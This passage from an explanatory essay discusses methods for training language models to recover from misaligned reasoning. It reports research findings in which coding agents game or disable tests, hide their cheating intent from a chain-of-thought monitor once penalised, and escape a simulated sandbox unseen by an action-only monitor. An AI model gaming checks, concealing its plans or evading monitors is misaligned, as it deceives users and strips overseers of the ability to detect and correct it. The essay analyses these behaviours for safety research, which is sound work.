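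The two methods differ in more than whose reasoning they use. Self-ReSET cuts each opening where the reasoning starts to go wrong and keeps replacing old openings, while RECAP cuts its openings at a fixed length and never replaces them. In mathematics, a model's old errors were less useful than a weaker model's errors, apparently because the model no longer made them. Showing that a model's own reasoning is what matters would require testing RECAP with another model's openings, cut and refreshed as in Self-ReSET.

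The hardest evaluation used reasoning in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually, hidden behind harmless-looking steps. It is also the evaluation that most resembles an agent talking itself into editing a test. The models trained with Self-ReSET responded safely in 23.5% and 37% of cases, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP. This is a large gain, but even the better model failed nearly two-thirds of the time.

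### Whose idea the misconduct is

In all these experiments, the harmful aim comes from the user and is visible in the request. A model can therefore recover by going back to the request, without examining the reasoning in between. One of Peng and colleagues' tests suggests that this may happen. They replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to give its final response without a chance to write an objection first. The 8B model trained with RECAP still responded safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after standard training.

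That is a useful safeguard against harmful requests, but it would do little for the coding agent. The instruction "Make the failing test pass" is harmless, and only the agent's plan to edit the test is wrong. Rereading the instruction might even make the plan look better. To recover, the agent has to recognise what is wrong with the plan, and these methods may not train it to do that. None of the three studies tested whether recovery from harmful requests carries over to deceiving a user or gaming a test.

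They also give little information about how often the model starts reasoning badly on its own. On disguised requests, the 8B model stopped to reconsider in 74.2% of cases after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after standard training. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to correct itself, and the rise in safe responses supports that reading. But a model would also reconsider more often if it started down unsafe paths more often. In one of their examples, the model identifies a hidden request for a gun part before it reconsiders, and readers could disagree about whether that is a bad start or just careful reading.

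Self-ReSET comes closer to the measurement needed. In runs without a supplied opening, it reports how often the final response was safe when the guard model had flagged the reasoning. This correction rate in ordinary use was substantially higher for Self-ReSET than for the other methods compared. The comparison omits the onset rate, which is the share of all runs with flagged reasoning, though it could be calculated from the same labels.

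### Misaligned steps have no answer key

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Responses to harmful requests are harder to grade, but a judge can usually tell whether they give dangerous help. GPT-4o's verdicts on the 250 responses agreed closely with those of human annotators, with an agreement score of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Graders have less evidence to go on when judging deception. "I fixed the function and all tests pass" reads the same whether or not it is true, so the grader has to know what the agent did. A developer can arrange this with a hidden check, like the true reward in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, but the check catches only the kinds of cheating that somebody anticipated.

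Individual steps are even harder to judge. An arithmetic error is wrong in any solution, but editing a test can be right or wrong depending on the test. It is misconduct if the test was correct, and good work if the test contradicts what the user asked for. The same sentence in a chain of thought could be the start of a hack or a sensible diagnosis, and a guard model that reads only the reasoning may be unable to tell which.

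When the guard model misses a bad plan, Self-ReSET has one fewer opening to train the agent on. When the guard model flags a sound plan, the agent practises continuing from a good start, which wastes some effort but does little harm as long as the final reward is correct. An error in the reward does more damage, because a final check that accepts edited tests rewards the bad plan itself. A developer with limited resources should therefore improve the outcome checks before perfecting the detection of bad steps.

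### Whether a written correction means a change of course

A model can change course without saying so. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a program. The supplied opening of the chain of thought calls the request unsafe and rules out giving any instructions. After RECAP training, the model doesn't retract this. It moves on to offering alternatives and then explains how to stop the program. The response is right, but someone reading the chain of thought would have expected a refusal.

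The opposite also happens, as when the agents wrote that they should not disable tests and then disabled them. In a related case, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit them anyway during reinforcement learning. In one run, the model gamed the tests, and its reasoning did not match the output that followed.

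That run included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's token probabilities. The original model would rarely write out a plan to cheat, so the penalty may have discouraged writing the plan more than it discouraged cheating. This cannot be the whole explanation, because excluding the chain of thought from the penalty did not always make the chain of thought match the output.

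A written objection is therefore not proof of recovery. One way to test whether the objection affects the coding agent's behavior would be to delete it from the agent's reasoning, leave the bad plan in place and let the agent continue several times. If the agent repairs the code just as often without the objection, the objection was not causing the repairs.

### Rewarding the result or rewarding repentance

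The difference matters when a developer decides what to reward. Suppose the visible tests pass in all four runs below, either because the agent repaired the code or because it edited the test. The table shows the reward each run earns under three kinds of grading.

| What the agent does | Hidden check of the code | Visible tests, plus 1 for a written objection | Visible tests, minus 1 for a written bad plan |
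|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code without planning an edit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plans the edit, objects, repairs the code | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plans the edit, objects, edits the test anyway | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Edits the test without writing a plan | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the hidden check distinguishes honest runs from dishonest ones. The bonus for objecting gives the highest reward to an agent that makes a bad plan and then writes an objection to it, whether or not it goes on to act honestly. The penalty for bad plans gives an agent that cheats without revealing it in its reasoning the same reward as one that does the work honestly.

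Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing misaligned reasoning can lead a model to hide its misconduct. They trained an agent to complete unfinished programs so that all the tests passed, while another model monitored its chain of thought and actions. The monitor was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the agent's reasoning. A little of this training reduced the cheating, but with more of it the agent still cheated at a significant rate and stopped writing down its intention, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating.

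In another account of its monitoring research, OpenAI gives two reasons why ungraded reasoning stays informative: a model loses no reward by writing a bad plan openly, and training favours whatever reasoning helps it reach a good final answer. RECAP and Self-ReSET keep this advantage because they reward only the final response. Self-ReSET's guard model reads the chain of thought, but only to choose where practice begins, so flagging a bad plan doesn't reduce the reward.

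Masked fine-tuning is a less certain case. It does not penalise the bad plan, but it teaches the agent to write the objection, whether or not the objection affects what the agent does next. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's review, discussed below, raised a similar worry that all supervised training on chains of thought might teach a model to make its reasoning look nice when it would otherwise have reasoned openly about misconduct.

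### When companies graded reasoning by accident

Developers can accidentally put training pressure on a model's reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its reinforcement learning graders had been able to read the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

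OpenAI argued that the damage was probably slight. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed about the same. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same result on that measure, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. It pointed out that a rare effect could have escaped both checks. Suppose the model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be about 15 runs in a million (the review says 150, apparently a multiplication error). The graders' average scores would barely change, but over a very large training run the model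 might still learn to leave such thoughts out.

According to the review, there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed signs of this kind. Even if it had, the review concluded, monitors would probably still catch harmful actions, because a model usually has to reason about an action to carry it out. But developers would no longer get early warning from the occasional remark that shows a model has bad aims before it acts on them.

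In recovery training, a model that stops mentioning its bad plans looks like one that has stopped making them. In either case, a guard model would flag fewer runs and the measured onset rate would fall. A developer who also graded the reasoning, even by accident, could not tell which had happened.

Rewarding only the final response, with the chain of thought hidden from graders, is safer than rewarding repentance, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning stays honest. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that new models sometimes train on text from older ones, whose reasoning may already be misleading. Either effect could be larger than that of the accidental grading.

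### Models that need to write less

All of these methods depend on the model writing its bad reasoning down. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its models struggled to control what their chains of thought contained, and called this limitation reassuring for safety. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase models' control over their chains of thought. Recovery training usually involves one or the other. Better base models could also do more reasoning without writing it down.

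In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described the same trend in pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that monitors rely on were weakening faster than the team had expected.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without instructions.

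In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

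A monitor that checks only actions would miss the coding agent's plan until the agent edited the test. If the agent can form that plan without writing it down, reading the chain of thought will not reveal it either. Self-ReSET would then have no opening to store, and a developer building masked examples would have no bad step to mask. The agent could still learn from the outcome if the final check caught the edited test, but it would learn to avoid the edit rather than to abandon a plan partway through.
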